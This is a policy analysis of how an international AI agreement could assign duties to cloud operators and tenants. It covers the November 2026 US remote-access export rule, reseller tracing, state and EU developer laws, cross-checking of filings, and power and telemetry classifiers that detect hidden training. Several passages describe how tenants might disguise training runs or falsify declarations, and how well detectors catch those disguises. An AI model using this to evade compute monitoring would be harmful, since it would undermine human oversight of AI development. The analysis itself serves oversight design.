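Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, mainly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. The cluster clauses were not the reason he gave. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, places its duties on developers and has no cluster clauses.

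The requirement to assess a customer's intentions is hard to meet because operators can't see what a job is for, and all these proposals share this weakness. A customer could be training a chatbot or a tool for designing weapons, and it has a strong incentive to describe the job as harmless when asked.

An agreement that limits the size of training runs can mostly be applied without knowing what a model is for. A tenant's use of 40,000 chips for 90 days would require a declaration whatever the model's purpose. Where purpose does matter, the law could require the tenant to sign a statement of it, and require the operator to keep the statement and report a clear mismatch, such as a customer that claims to run a small online shop but uses 40,000 chips. If an agreement banned a type of research at any scale, however, an operator's records would be of little use in finding it.

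Congress has focused more narrowly on whether Chinese companies may rent chips they are not allowed to buy. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit power to control foreigners' access to US technology over a network. The House of Representatives passed it by a large majority in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. Another measure, the Cloud Security Act, dates from June 2026. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for the rule it issued in November 2026.

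### The export rule of November 2026

This rule is the closest thing in force to an operator's duty under an AI agreement, but it has a different aim. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes that aim as stopping companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current official term for AI.) The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, and Commerce issued it.

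Before November, the bureau's legal opinions allowed a Chinese company to rent chips in Malaysia that US law prevented it from importing. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that the bureau concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and confirmed this in 2014. Commerce has narrowed that position without abandoning it. The rule still regulates the supply of chips, but it makes the license depend on who will use them remotely.

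The central provision is section 744.24 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It applies when a data center in any country provides "significant" computing power to companies from Macau or from the countries under US arms embargoes, known as Country Group D:5. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) counts 22 countries in the group, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

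The duty to obtain a license falls first on whoever exports the chips, reexports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a country. It can later pass to the data center. If a center receives chips for permitted customers and then starts to serve companies from the listed places above the limit, "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer" must obtain a license, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that this applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale.

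A new customer can therefore trigger a license requirement even if the chips don't move. The US wording could help fill the gap in the transfer clause of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. However, like the US chemical and nuclear rules, the US wording doesn't rank the owner and the operator.

A license is necessary only if the supplier has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, and officials can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids the facts. An operator that never asks who owns its largest customer therefore can't rely on its ignorance. But an operator that asks, checks the answers and is still deceived by a convincing shell company may have broken no rule, and the shell company can keep using the chips until someone discovers the deception.

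**The limit.** Computing power is significant when it exceeds 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that US export controls use to compare chips. For a single chip:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The multiplication adjusts for chips performing short operations faster than long ones. If a chip supports several formats, the highest result counts. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. A customer therefore exceeds the limit of 12,000,000 with the 759th H100 (12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.3).

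| Nvidia chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillions of operations per second) | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 759 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 334 |

Inquisitr reports a TechCrunch estimate of about 750 H100s or H200s, which matches the formula's result if the chip's speed is rounded up to 1,000 trillion operations per second. T's 40,000 H100s come to about 633 million TPP, or 53 times the limit. 759 H100s are very few by the standards of leading AI companies. At 40% utilization, they would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but less than six weeks to perform 10²⁴, the draft treaty's legal limit for training.

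TPP measures capacity, whereas the treaty proposals measure total computation. An operator can therefore apply the limit before a job starts, by counting chips and checking a data sheet, without estimating utilization. But a capacity limit doesn't reflect how long the chips run. At 40% utilization, 800 H100s exceed the limit even if they run for only four hours and perform about 4.6 × 10²¹ operations, while 700 H100s stay below it even if they run for a year and perform about 9 × 10²⁴. An AI agreement might use capacity to decide which tenants an operator has to check, and total computation to decide which runs must be declared.

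Morrison Foerster explains that the rule counts "linked data centers" together, so an operator can't stay under the limit by spreading one customer over several buildings. Linked data centers are facilities networked to share resources, balance work and replicate data as a unified whole. Many cloud regions work roughly like this, so a large operator may have to count across a whole network. The firm suggests that operators consider separating the computing they provide to customers from the listed places.

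It is less clear whether an operator must add its customers' computing power together. The bureau's summary refers in one place to access for "an entity" and in another to volumes supplied to "companies". Suppose two unrelated Chinese customers each rent 400 H100s at the same site. Each has 6.3 million TPP, and a cautious operator would count the combined 12.7 million. The bureau is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on the threshold and the method of aggregation.

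Under the ultimate-parent test, a customer counts as Chinese if its headquarters are in China or if the company at the top of its ownership chain has its headquarters there, so a subsidiary registered in Singapore can still count as Chinese. The test already applied to companies that obtained the chips themselves, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance the previous May, and section 744.24 extends it to companies that rent them. Operators must also investigate direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed places, which may reveal investors other than the ultimate parent. The presence of such an investor wouldn't by itself meet the test, but it could raise questions about who really controls the customer.

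**Existing customers.** The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. A data center that was already serving companies from the listed places above the limit has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license, or it will "face future export restrictions". According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*, the May guidance had let genuine data center operators who otherwise complied with export law keep using and servicing the chips they had. Morrison Foerster considers some of the bureau's new statements about the legality of earlier deployments open to challenge, so operators may contest the provision.

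The bureau will decide license applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to suggest products or posts. To apply this exemption, the operator needs to know the purpose of a job. A Chinese retailer with 2,000 H100s needs no license for its recommendations, but the operator would need one if the retailer trained a chatbot on the same machines. The operator could ask for a signed statement of purpose, but would struggle to disprove it without looking at customer content, which contracts and privacy law may forbid.

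A separate part of the rule requires licenses for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on to others. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

The rule is a US export control that no other government has agreed to. The United States can apply it abroad only because the chips depend on American technology. The bureau has warned that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter chip controls. The rule applies based on where a tenant's parent company is, not how large a model the tenant trains, so an American company could train a model of any size in the same hall without a license under section 744.24. As a precedent, the rule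 shows that a government is willing to make operators count chips per customer, combine sites and trace ownership. It has been in force for less than three weeks, which is too short to show whether operators can do these things well.

### Resellers and the real user

Tracing ownership is hardest when the operator's customer is a reseller, as Microsoft is when it rents on capacity from a neocloud.

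The 2024 proposal dealt with this by giving resellers duties too. A US provider would have had to make sure that its foreign resellers also identified their customers, and to stop dealing with those that didn't. The November 2026 rule instead covers computing power that a data center provides "directly or indirectly", and access "to or for" a company from one of the listed places. Inquisitr notes that it also applies to brokers.

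Suppose an operator in Malaysia rents 2,000 H100s to a reseller in Singapore, which rents 500 to each of four customers. Each customer has 7.9 million TPP, which is below the limit. But two of them are subsidiaries of one Chinese company, which therefore has 1,000 chips and 15.8 million TPP, above the limit. The operator's records show only the reseller. The reseller knows its four customers but may not know that two of them share a parent. Only someone with both the list of users and the ownership records can see that the parent is over the limit.

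Under the knowledge test, the operator doesn't have to make every possible effort to identify every user, but it can't ignore warning signs, such as a small reseller placing an enormous order or refusing to identify its customers. An AI agreement could set a clearer standard by forbidding an operator to supply a reseller with more than a certain amount of capacity unless the reseller discloses its large users and their parent companies. Resellers would object to giving a customer list to a supplier that could then approach those customers directly. The reseller could instead send the names to the national authority and give the operator only a reference number for each user.

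Sometimes the United States relies on the recipient's own checks. One condition in a January 2026 Federal Register rule on certain chip exports to China is that the final recipient use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from gaining remote access. This makes a company in China responsible for screening users under US export policy. American officials would find it hard to confirm this screening because they have no general right to inspect a Chinese data center, though a treaty could provide one.

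Megaspeed, a data center company based in Singapore, is the best-known recent case, though much of it remains unproven. Inquisitr, citing Axios and The Wall Street Journal, reports that the company has subsidiaries in Malaysia and has bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Stan reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed of passing on Nvidia chips. Inquisitr, citing Politico, says the company is accused of using subsidiaries to arrange the movement of hundreds of thousands of processors into China.

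Physical diversion and remote rental need different safeguards. To detect that a company has shipped chips across a border, an inspector would need to compare the serial numbers in the racks with the manufacturer's sales records, because checks on cloud customers will not reveal that chips have left the data center. If a company keeps the chips in Malaysia and rents them to Chinese customers, the serial numbers will match and the evidence will be in the customer files. Under the bureau's earlier opinions, such rentals were generally thought to be lawful before November 2026.

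In either case, the operator itself might be breaking the rules, and it would also be keeping the records. Know-your-customer (KYC) duties give it no reason to report itself. An authority would need evidence from outside the company, such as the manufacturer's delivery records, the site owner's electricity readings, or tenants' statements about which chips they rented and when.

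## Duties placed on the tenant, and duties shared by both

An operator can count the chips a customer rents, but it has to rely on the customer's account of most of what happens on them. The customer chooses the job, supplies the code and decides when the model is finished. Current AI laws therefore place most of their duties on the company that develops the model, wherever it does its computing.

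### What only the tenant knows

Tenant T, which has 40,000 chips on the hypothetical campus, knows the size and purpose of its model, which safety tests the model has taken, and which it failed. It also knows how much computing it uses in total, including on machines it owns or rents elsewhere. If the law requires T to make the declaration, the authority gets one account of the whole run instead of a partial account from each provider.

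The tenant's knowledge becomes more important as training methods improve. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that better algorithms may greatly increase what developers can achieve with a given amount of computing. If so, T could rent the same chips for another 90 days and train a far more capable model, and the operator's bills would look identical. US Senator Mark Warner's proposed Secure AI Act already defines a frontier model by its capabilities instead of a computing threshold, according to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding. An operator that saw only chip-hours couldn't apply that definition.

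Heim and colleagues warn that reports from developers, who are the tenants here, may be unreliable because the incentives to obscure results are growing. They present the cloud operator's role as an addition to developers' duties.

### Developer duties in current law

The EU AI Act binds the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Providers outside the EU must also comply. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will.

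T would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on the eighth day of its run, but it would probably have to give the notice sooner because it plans a run 12 times that size. According to one of the Act's recitals, developers reserve computing far enough ahead to know before training ends whether they will cross the threshold. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A cloud company that only rents out the chips has none of these duties.

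The duties depend on where T offers its model. If T trained in Ireland but used the model only inside its own offices in Asia, it would probably have no duties to the Commission. An agreement on training runs would have to cover that run too.

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026 (New York Law Journal, 2025). It covers developers who train, or start to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The largest developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

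Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, and that amendments Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law. The Department of Financial Services, which will write the detailed rules, also supervises New York's banks and so has experience with know-your-customer checks. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* adds that the state's attorney general will share enforcement.

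The New York law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains. A foreign company that rented chips in Buffalo would arguably be developing its model in New York, even if it had no office or customers in the state. Of the three laws, New York's comes closest to covering a tenant based on the location of the chips it rents.

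Neither state requires advance notice of a particular training run, and both reserve their heaviest duties for companies with high revenue. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* gives the threshold as $500 million a year. New York's original version instead used a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. If T were a well-funded start-up with no revenue, its $173 million run would have met the old test, but T would escape the heaviest duties under the new one. A treaty that limits training runs couldn't use a revenue test, because a run uses the same amount of computing whatever the company earns.

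The state laws may not last. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), a draft Senate bill would override state laws but place a duty of care on AI companies, so developers would still have duties under federal law.

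### Whom a superintelligence ban would bind

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026 but which has not become law, goes much further. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy a superintelligent system. Their definition includes a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. In a rented data center, the ban would apply first to the tenant. The summary mentions no separate duty for the company that runs the chips.

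The bill's own text has more verbs. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article in a libertarian magazine, nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research. Each verb could apply to a different company:

- "Develop" and "deploy" describe T. The ban on deployment includes internal use, so T couldn't escape it by keeping the model in-house.
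- "Possess" could describe the operator too, because T's model sits on the operator's disks. A court might decide that a company doesn't possess a file it can't read.
- "Fund" could describe T's investors. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and also rent chips to it.

Reason adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. If storing a tenant's model counted as possession, an operator that ignored obvious signs of a banned system might be reckless. Operators would then want to inspect customer content to protect themselves, and tenants would resist. A treaty's implementing law should specify whether hosting a model counts as possessing it.

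Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the same bill would require developers to submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before development and get its approval before public deployment. T would therefore have to describe its model before training it, which neither state law requires.

Other bills would place duties on different parties. S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill, defines the developer as a person that "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced AI system. This definition would cover a company that bought T's finished model, but not the operator whose chips trained it. An earlier Sanders bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would halt the construction of new data centers until Congress passes AI safeguards. It would burden site owners and operators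 that want to expand, but T could keep training in an existing data center.

### Tenants beyond the law's reach

A duty on the tenant has little effect if the host state can't enforce it. If the tenant has no property in that state, the state might have to ask a foreign court to collect a fine, and many courts refuse to enforce another country's public penalties.

The EU AI Act requires most providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before they put a model on the market. An AI agreement could similarly require a foreign tenant to appoint a local representative before renting a large number of chips. The authority would then have someone to send questions to, though the representative may not have the money to pay a large fine.

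Tenants with little capital are harder to deter. Sanders and Casar propose prison terms of up to 20 years for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Dissolution would be a serious threat to Google or Anthropic, but a shell company set up for one training run loses little if it is dissolved after the model is finished. Its owners can copy the model and start another company. A deposit would work better. The authority could hold one month's rent for T's chips, about $58 million, until it had accepted T's final figures. Honest start-ups would object to locking up so much cash, so the authority could accept a bank guarantee instead.

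Neither a deposit nor a representative helps if T lies and nobody finds out. To detect a lie, the authority needs a second report on the same job, which the operator can provide.

### Matching two declarations

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, came close to a shared scheme. Besides its rules for cluster operators, one version would have required developers to report safety incidents, according to the California Legislature's summary. But the bill didn't require officials to compare what the operator and the developer said.

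A shared design could add that comparison. No country is known to run the following scheme, but each step uses information one of the companies already has.

1. The operator declares its capacity, meaning the number, type and location of its chips.
2. Before it supplies a large allocation to one tenant, the operator sends the authority the tenant's name, the number of chips and the dates. The authority issues a reference number.
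3. The tenant uses that number to declare the job, including its purpose, planned total of FLOP, planned safety tests and any other providers it will use.
4. The authority compares the two filings and confirms to the operator that the tenant has filed. The operator may not switch on the allocation without that confirmation.
5. When the job ends, the operator reports the chip-hours it supplied, the tenant reports the FLOP it used, and the authority compares them again.

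It's safer to define a "large" allocation by how much computing the chips could do than by the size of the run T plans. If T had to declare only runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, it could say nothing and later claim that it had expected to stay below the limit. At 60% utilization, the top of the typical range, H100s need about 46 million chip-hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. T's contract is for 86.4 million, so T would have to file even if it planned a smaller run. The operator would add up all of T's rentals, so T couldn't avoid the duty by signing several small contracts.

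A tenant that files nothing gets no access to chips, wherever it is headquartered. This solves much of the jurisdiction problem, because the host state has power over the operator. The delay should be small compared with the weeks companies spend negotiating a contract of this size, provided the confirmation in step 4 is automatic and isn't a licensing requirement in disguise.

The table compares this design with laws that put each duty on only one of the companies.

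| Duty | Operator only | Tenant only | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare | The operator declares its chips and guesses which customers are training large models | The tenant declares its run, but nobody confirms how many chips it has | The operator declares chips and large allocations; the tenant declares the job |
| Keep records | Bills and usage logs survive, but not test results | Training logs and test results survive, but the tenant can alter them | Each company keeps its own records, so a false entry has to agree with the other's |
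| Report | The operator reports a customer that passes a threshold | The tenant reports accidents and changes to its plan | The operator reports changes in the allocation; the tenant reports changes to the job and safety incidents |
| Admit inspectors | Inspectors see the machines but can't interpret the job | Inspectors can read the code but may have no right to enter the hall | The operator opens the hall and the tenant explains the code |
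| Stop a job | The operator can close the account, which also stops the tenant's lawful work | The tenant can stop one run, but may refuse | The authority orders the tenant to stop, and the operator cuts it off if it misses the deadline |

The shared model costs more because two companies have to file and the authority needs staff who understand both filings. The operator's ordinary records are sufficient for customers that never rent enough chips to train a large model, so the second filing would affect only a few companies.

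### When the declarations disagree

To compare the filings, the authority can work out what utilization the tenant's figure implies:

implied utilization = declared FLOP ÷ (chips × peak FLOP per second × seconds)

If T's 40,000 chips ran at their peak speed for 90 days, they would perform 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. T honestly reports 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which implies about 40% utilization. This is well within the usual range of 20% to 60%, and the filings match.

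Suppose T declares only 5 × 10²⁵. The implied utilization is 16%, which is suspiciously low for a company paying $1.92 million a day. The authority should question T first, because the operator's figures cover only chips and dates, and only T can say what the chips were doing. T might have a good answer. If many of its chips were idle after a failed run, the operator's power readings should be lower for those weeks. If T used the remaining capacity to serve a finished model, it should have logs of the queries. If T passed 15,000 chips to another company, it is a reseller and has to name its customer.

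If T's training logs show 1.2 × 10²⁶ and its managers knew this when they filed, T is at fault for a false declaration. An honest mistake should be treated more leniently. SB 53 bars false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. The same exception would be appropriate for a tenant whose run grew by a fifth because training went badly, as long as it corrected its declaration promptly.

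The operator in this example should not be liable, because it reported the right chips, dates and customer and could not check T's FLOP figure. Banking law offers a precedent for this kind of protection, since international anti-money-laundering standards tell states to protect banks from confidentiality lawsuits when they report a suspicious customer in good faith. The operator needs that protection too, or T could sue it for breaching the secrecy clause in their contract.

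An operator should, however, lose this protection if it skipped the identity checks, filed late, or ignored facts that contradicted the tenant's statements. Otherwise, it could file a form every month and stop paying attention. The "knowledge" standard in the November 2026 export rule, which treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, would also fit here.

Sometimes the operator has to explain a mismatch between its report and the tenant's declaration. If the operator mistakenly reports 14,000 chips and T truthfully declares 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the implied utilization is 114%. That is impossible unless T also used chips elsewhere, which its declaration should list. If the declaration lists none, the authority should check the operator's inventory. If the operator supplied chips before T had filed anything, both companies are at fault, T for not filing and the operator for switching on the machines.

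Matching the filings would not catch a careful lie. T could declare 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about half the true figure. That is below the treaty's threshold and implies 21% utilization, which is within the usual range, so the authority would need random audits or better measurements to detect the lie. T would at least have signed a specific statement that its own engineers would know to be false, and SB 53 already protects certain employees who report serious dangers. Matching would also fail if T and the operator agreed on their false figures in advance.

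### Operators that train their own models

Agreement between the operator's and tenant's filings is weakest as evidence when one company makes both. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it controls. xAI does the same on a smaller scale in Atlanta, where it has about 11,000 H100s in a shared building. To cover such internal use, as Heim and colleagues propose, a law could require the operator's research division to file as a tenant. Both filings would then come from departments under the same chief executive, so they would not be independent evidence.

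The authority can still check part of the tenant's account with outsiders. In Atlanta, Nvidia knows how many chips it sold, and the landlord knows how much power the hall uses. Those figures limit how much computing xAI could hide there. At 40% utilization, 11,000 H100s would need about 263 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. If the authority can confirm the number of chips, it can rule out a secret 90-day run of that size on those H100s alone, even if it doesn't trust xAI's account of each job.

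Google is a harder case because it designs its own chips, so the manufacturer's figures are partly Google's own. The authority would have to ask Broadcom, which supplies the chips, or the factories that make them.

Customers can help check an operator that both rents out chips and trains models. Suppose the operator of T's campus says that it uses 15,000 chips for its own research, rents 40,000 to T, and rents 45,000 to small customers. T confirms its 40,000 in its own filing. To complete a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, the operator would need about 32,000 chips, so it would have to report about 17,000 of them as rented to customers that don't exist. An auditor could check a random sample of the small accounts for real payments and real people. This check fails if the operator has no outside customers, as may be the case in Atlanta.

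Other governments may not trust a national authority that supervises its own country's leading AI company. Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't yet verify each other's compliance with rules on data center computing. They think verification could become possible within a few years, with special hardware in data centers and a jointly checked facility for analyzing sensitive results. Until then, foreign inspectors would be most useful at sites where the operator is its own tenant, because no independent company there can contradict the operator's declaration.

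### Renting from a rival

Anthropic rents chips from Google and from SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, and OpenAI rents from Microsoft, so both developers depend on competitors. Each tenant's declaration would contain facts its supplier would want, such as the planned size of the tenant's next model.

The tenant should therefore send its declaration directly to the authority. The operator needs to learn only that the tenant has filed. The operator would learn nothing new about the tenant, its rival, because it already knows how many chips it is renting out and for how long.

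This secrecy prevents the operator from noticing that T's declaration is false, so it would be unfair to blame the operator for missing the lie. As a compromise, the operator could see the type of job T declared, such as "training" or "inference", but not its size or purpose. If T declared inference and then asked the operator's engineers for help with a huge training run, the operator would have to report the contradiction.

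An operator could also misuse the reporting system against a competitor. Google, for example, might report Anthropic over every small irregularity, and each inquiry would take up the time of Anthropic's engineers. Good-faith protection shouldn't cover a report that the operator knows is baseless. The authority could compare how often an operator reports rivals with how often it reports its own research teams, though with so few large customers the comparison might be weak evidence.

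An operator may also want to protect its tenant. Google and Amazon are investors in Anthropic as well as its suppliers, so they would lose money in both roles if an authority stopped a large Claude training run. This gives them a reason to overlook warning signs, which is an argument for random audits rather than reliance on the operator's vigilance.

Heim and colleagues note that competition authorities in the United States and Britain were already examining such partnerships in 2024. They expect oversight of compute providers to have little effect on competition, because it would cover only the largest providers and only customers whose jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. This is reassuring for the cloud market as a whole, but much less so for frontier AI, where those few providers and customers are often each other's main competitors.

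## Tracing a large job to a tenant

An authority can compare an operator's filing with a tenant's only if it knows that both describe the same job. Cloud operators track accounts, servers and hours, whereas an AI agreement would limit training runs, and one run may involve thousands of servers and more than one account. Workload attribution connects the operator's records to training runs by establishing which tenant ran a given job and which separate jobs belong to one project. The operator has to link an account to a legal person, link chips to the account, group jobs into projects, work out what kind of project each one is, and measure its computation. Errors in early steps carry through to later ones, so if the operator links an account to the wrong company, it will attribute the computation to that company even if it measures the amount correctly.

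### From an account to a project

To link an account to a legal person, the operator starts with the customer's name, billing address, tax identifiers and sometimes official identity documents. It can also use internet addresses, time zones and the language set on the customer's devices. The check should identify a registered company with known owners. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of this information. They suggest borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from banks, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on whoever ultimately controls the customer. Doing this for every account would cost far too much, but very few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model. A customer may later sell its account or have it stolen, so the operator should repeat the check when usage rises sharply.

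Linking chips to the account is easier. The operator's allocation log shows which servers each account had and when, and the operator bills from it. Operators charge for on-demand servers by periods as short as a second, and for reserved servers by the day or month. The log yields a total in chip-hours, which is 86.4 million for Tenant T. Heim and colleagues consider this kind of record very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter, but the operator can still make mistakes. It may count a broken server and its replacement twice, or divide one chip among several small customers and credit it to only one of them. If the account belongs to a reseller, the log identifies only the reseller.

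Grouping jobs into projects is harder, because one training run may appear as many jobs in the operator's software. A 90-day run on 40,000 chips will probably crash and restart many times, and each restart may get a new job number. T might also run dozens of unrelated experiments side by side. The best evidence is traffic between servers. Chips that train one model exchange data constantly, so heavy traffic between two servers suggests that they are working on the same job, even if the operator can't tell what the job is. The network's layout can rule out some groupings, since servers with no path between them can't share a job. Storage records may also help, because a job that begins by loading the file another job has just saved is probably a continuation of that job.

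An operator might count one run as several small ones that each fall below the declaration threshold, or mistake ten separate experiments for one giant model. Some cases, such as whether a failed first attempt counts toward the final run, have no right answer until the treaty sets a rule. Heim and colleagues point out that a customer's total computing is an upper limit on any single job. A law could therefore treat all of a tenant's computing as one project unless the tenant shows otherwise. Heim and colleagues also want operators to record both the speed and the total amount of computation, because a customer could train part of a model in one account and continue in another, or with another provider.

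### Signals outside the job

The next step is workload classification, which means inferring from outside measurements what kind of job is running, for example training or inference. Operators have several signals for this that don't require reading customer content.

The number of chips and the length of the rental show whether a large training run was possible. Network traffic helps distinguish training from inference. A training cluster repeats the same exchanges among its own servers and sends little to the internet, while a cluster that answers queries communicates with its users all day. The chips also have built-in counters for things like temperature, memory use and power.

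Power draw differs because the chips in a large training run work in step. They all compute, pause to exchange results, and compute again, often about once a second. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as thousands of chips running at or near their rated power for days to months, whereas power use for inference rises and falls with users' requests. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which training left about 3% of the power supply unused at its peaks, compared with about 21% for inference.

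Operators often collect such data already. Heim and colleagues interviewed six operators between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that both large and small ones use cluster and server measurements to understand and optimize their customers' work. The type of contract affects how much an operator can see. In bare-metal rental, the operator may be unable to read the chips' counters and have only power and network traffic data.

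### How well classification works

Researchers have tested classification much more seriously in 2026 than before. The newest study, Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), recorded 23.4 hours of current from a probe clamped to the power cable of one Nvidia H200. Unlike most earlier classifiers, which learned from examples of AI training, this one learned only from permitted work, in this case inference and idling, and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including deliberately disguised training. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

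The method needs an honest and complete recording of the permitted work, made on the operator's own chips. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor's alarm was on for almost all idle time, which an inspector would notice at once. When some training got into the recording, the monitor missed later training and gave no sign of a problem. Inspectors can test a monitor by running a known training job, but that doesn't expose every failure. The method suits a company that runs the same inference service on the same chips for months. It is much less suited to a busy cloud, because each new customer brings new permitted work that somebody has to record before the monitoring is useful.

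A single meter for a whole facility would be far cheaper than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that tracks training's once-a-second rhythm in the power draw, even as the rhythm drifts. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, it found at least 96% of undisguised runs in five-minute recordings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. That rate would mean about three false alarms a day, but combining the recordings cut it to roughly one in a thousand per day. The most effective disguise tested escaped detection for a day in 13% of cases, but in a small-scale test, training an equally good model with it took 93% more computation.

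These power readings were simulated, because companies don't share their facility measurements. In the simulation, one large run shared the meter with eight small training and fine-tuning jobs, and the detector could find the large run even when it drew only 20% of the power. On T's campus, the detector would probably show that somebody was training, but it couldn't identify T as the tenant or measure the size of T's run. Other machinery with a regular cycle could also trigger it.

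*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) covers a wider variety of workloads but uses much shorter recordings. Its data are 930 five-second recordings from one H200, covering 17 openly available language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. The classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

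The most practical study for a cloud operator is probably *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), because it needed no new equipment. Rahman and Tajdari read nine built-in counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, and identified training with 98.2% accuracy. On ordinary jobs, accuracy stayed above 99% for types of chip that were not in the classifier's training data. They also considered a cloud tenant who controls its own software but not the operator's management layer. The operator can trust the counters in that case, but an outside inspector who doesn't trust the operator can rely on them only if tamper-resistant hardware protects the readings.

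Despite its 98% accuracy, the classifier would raise many false alarms in practice. Its false-positive rate in this study was about 3%, so an operator that classified one inference customer's work every 30 seconds would get about 86 false alarms a day from that customer. Averaging over hours would remove many of them, but not those caused by normal work that resembles training. Detection also fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest disguises that the classifier had not learned from.

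A 2022 classifier, built on data from a computing cluster at MIT, reached 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues were cautious about it because the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of machine, and because a 5% error rate may be too high when an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. The first objection also applies to the 2026 studies. They include deliberately disguised jobs, which is an advance, but the researchers both disguised the jobs and tried to detect them, and none of the studies observed paying cloud customers.

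These studies used fairly current chips, but their jobs were much smaller than a leading training run. Kimpson used a model with 168 million parameters on one chip, and Rahman and Tajdari used models with up to 70 billion parameters on up to eight chips, while T uses 5,000 times as many chips. Larger jobs may well be easier to spot. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of their disguised multi-chip runs, partly because of the data that chips must exchange. A greater worry is reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Because generating answers is inference, such a run may look like inference much of the time, and the ordinary training jobs in these studies were mostly of more traditional kinds.

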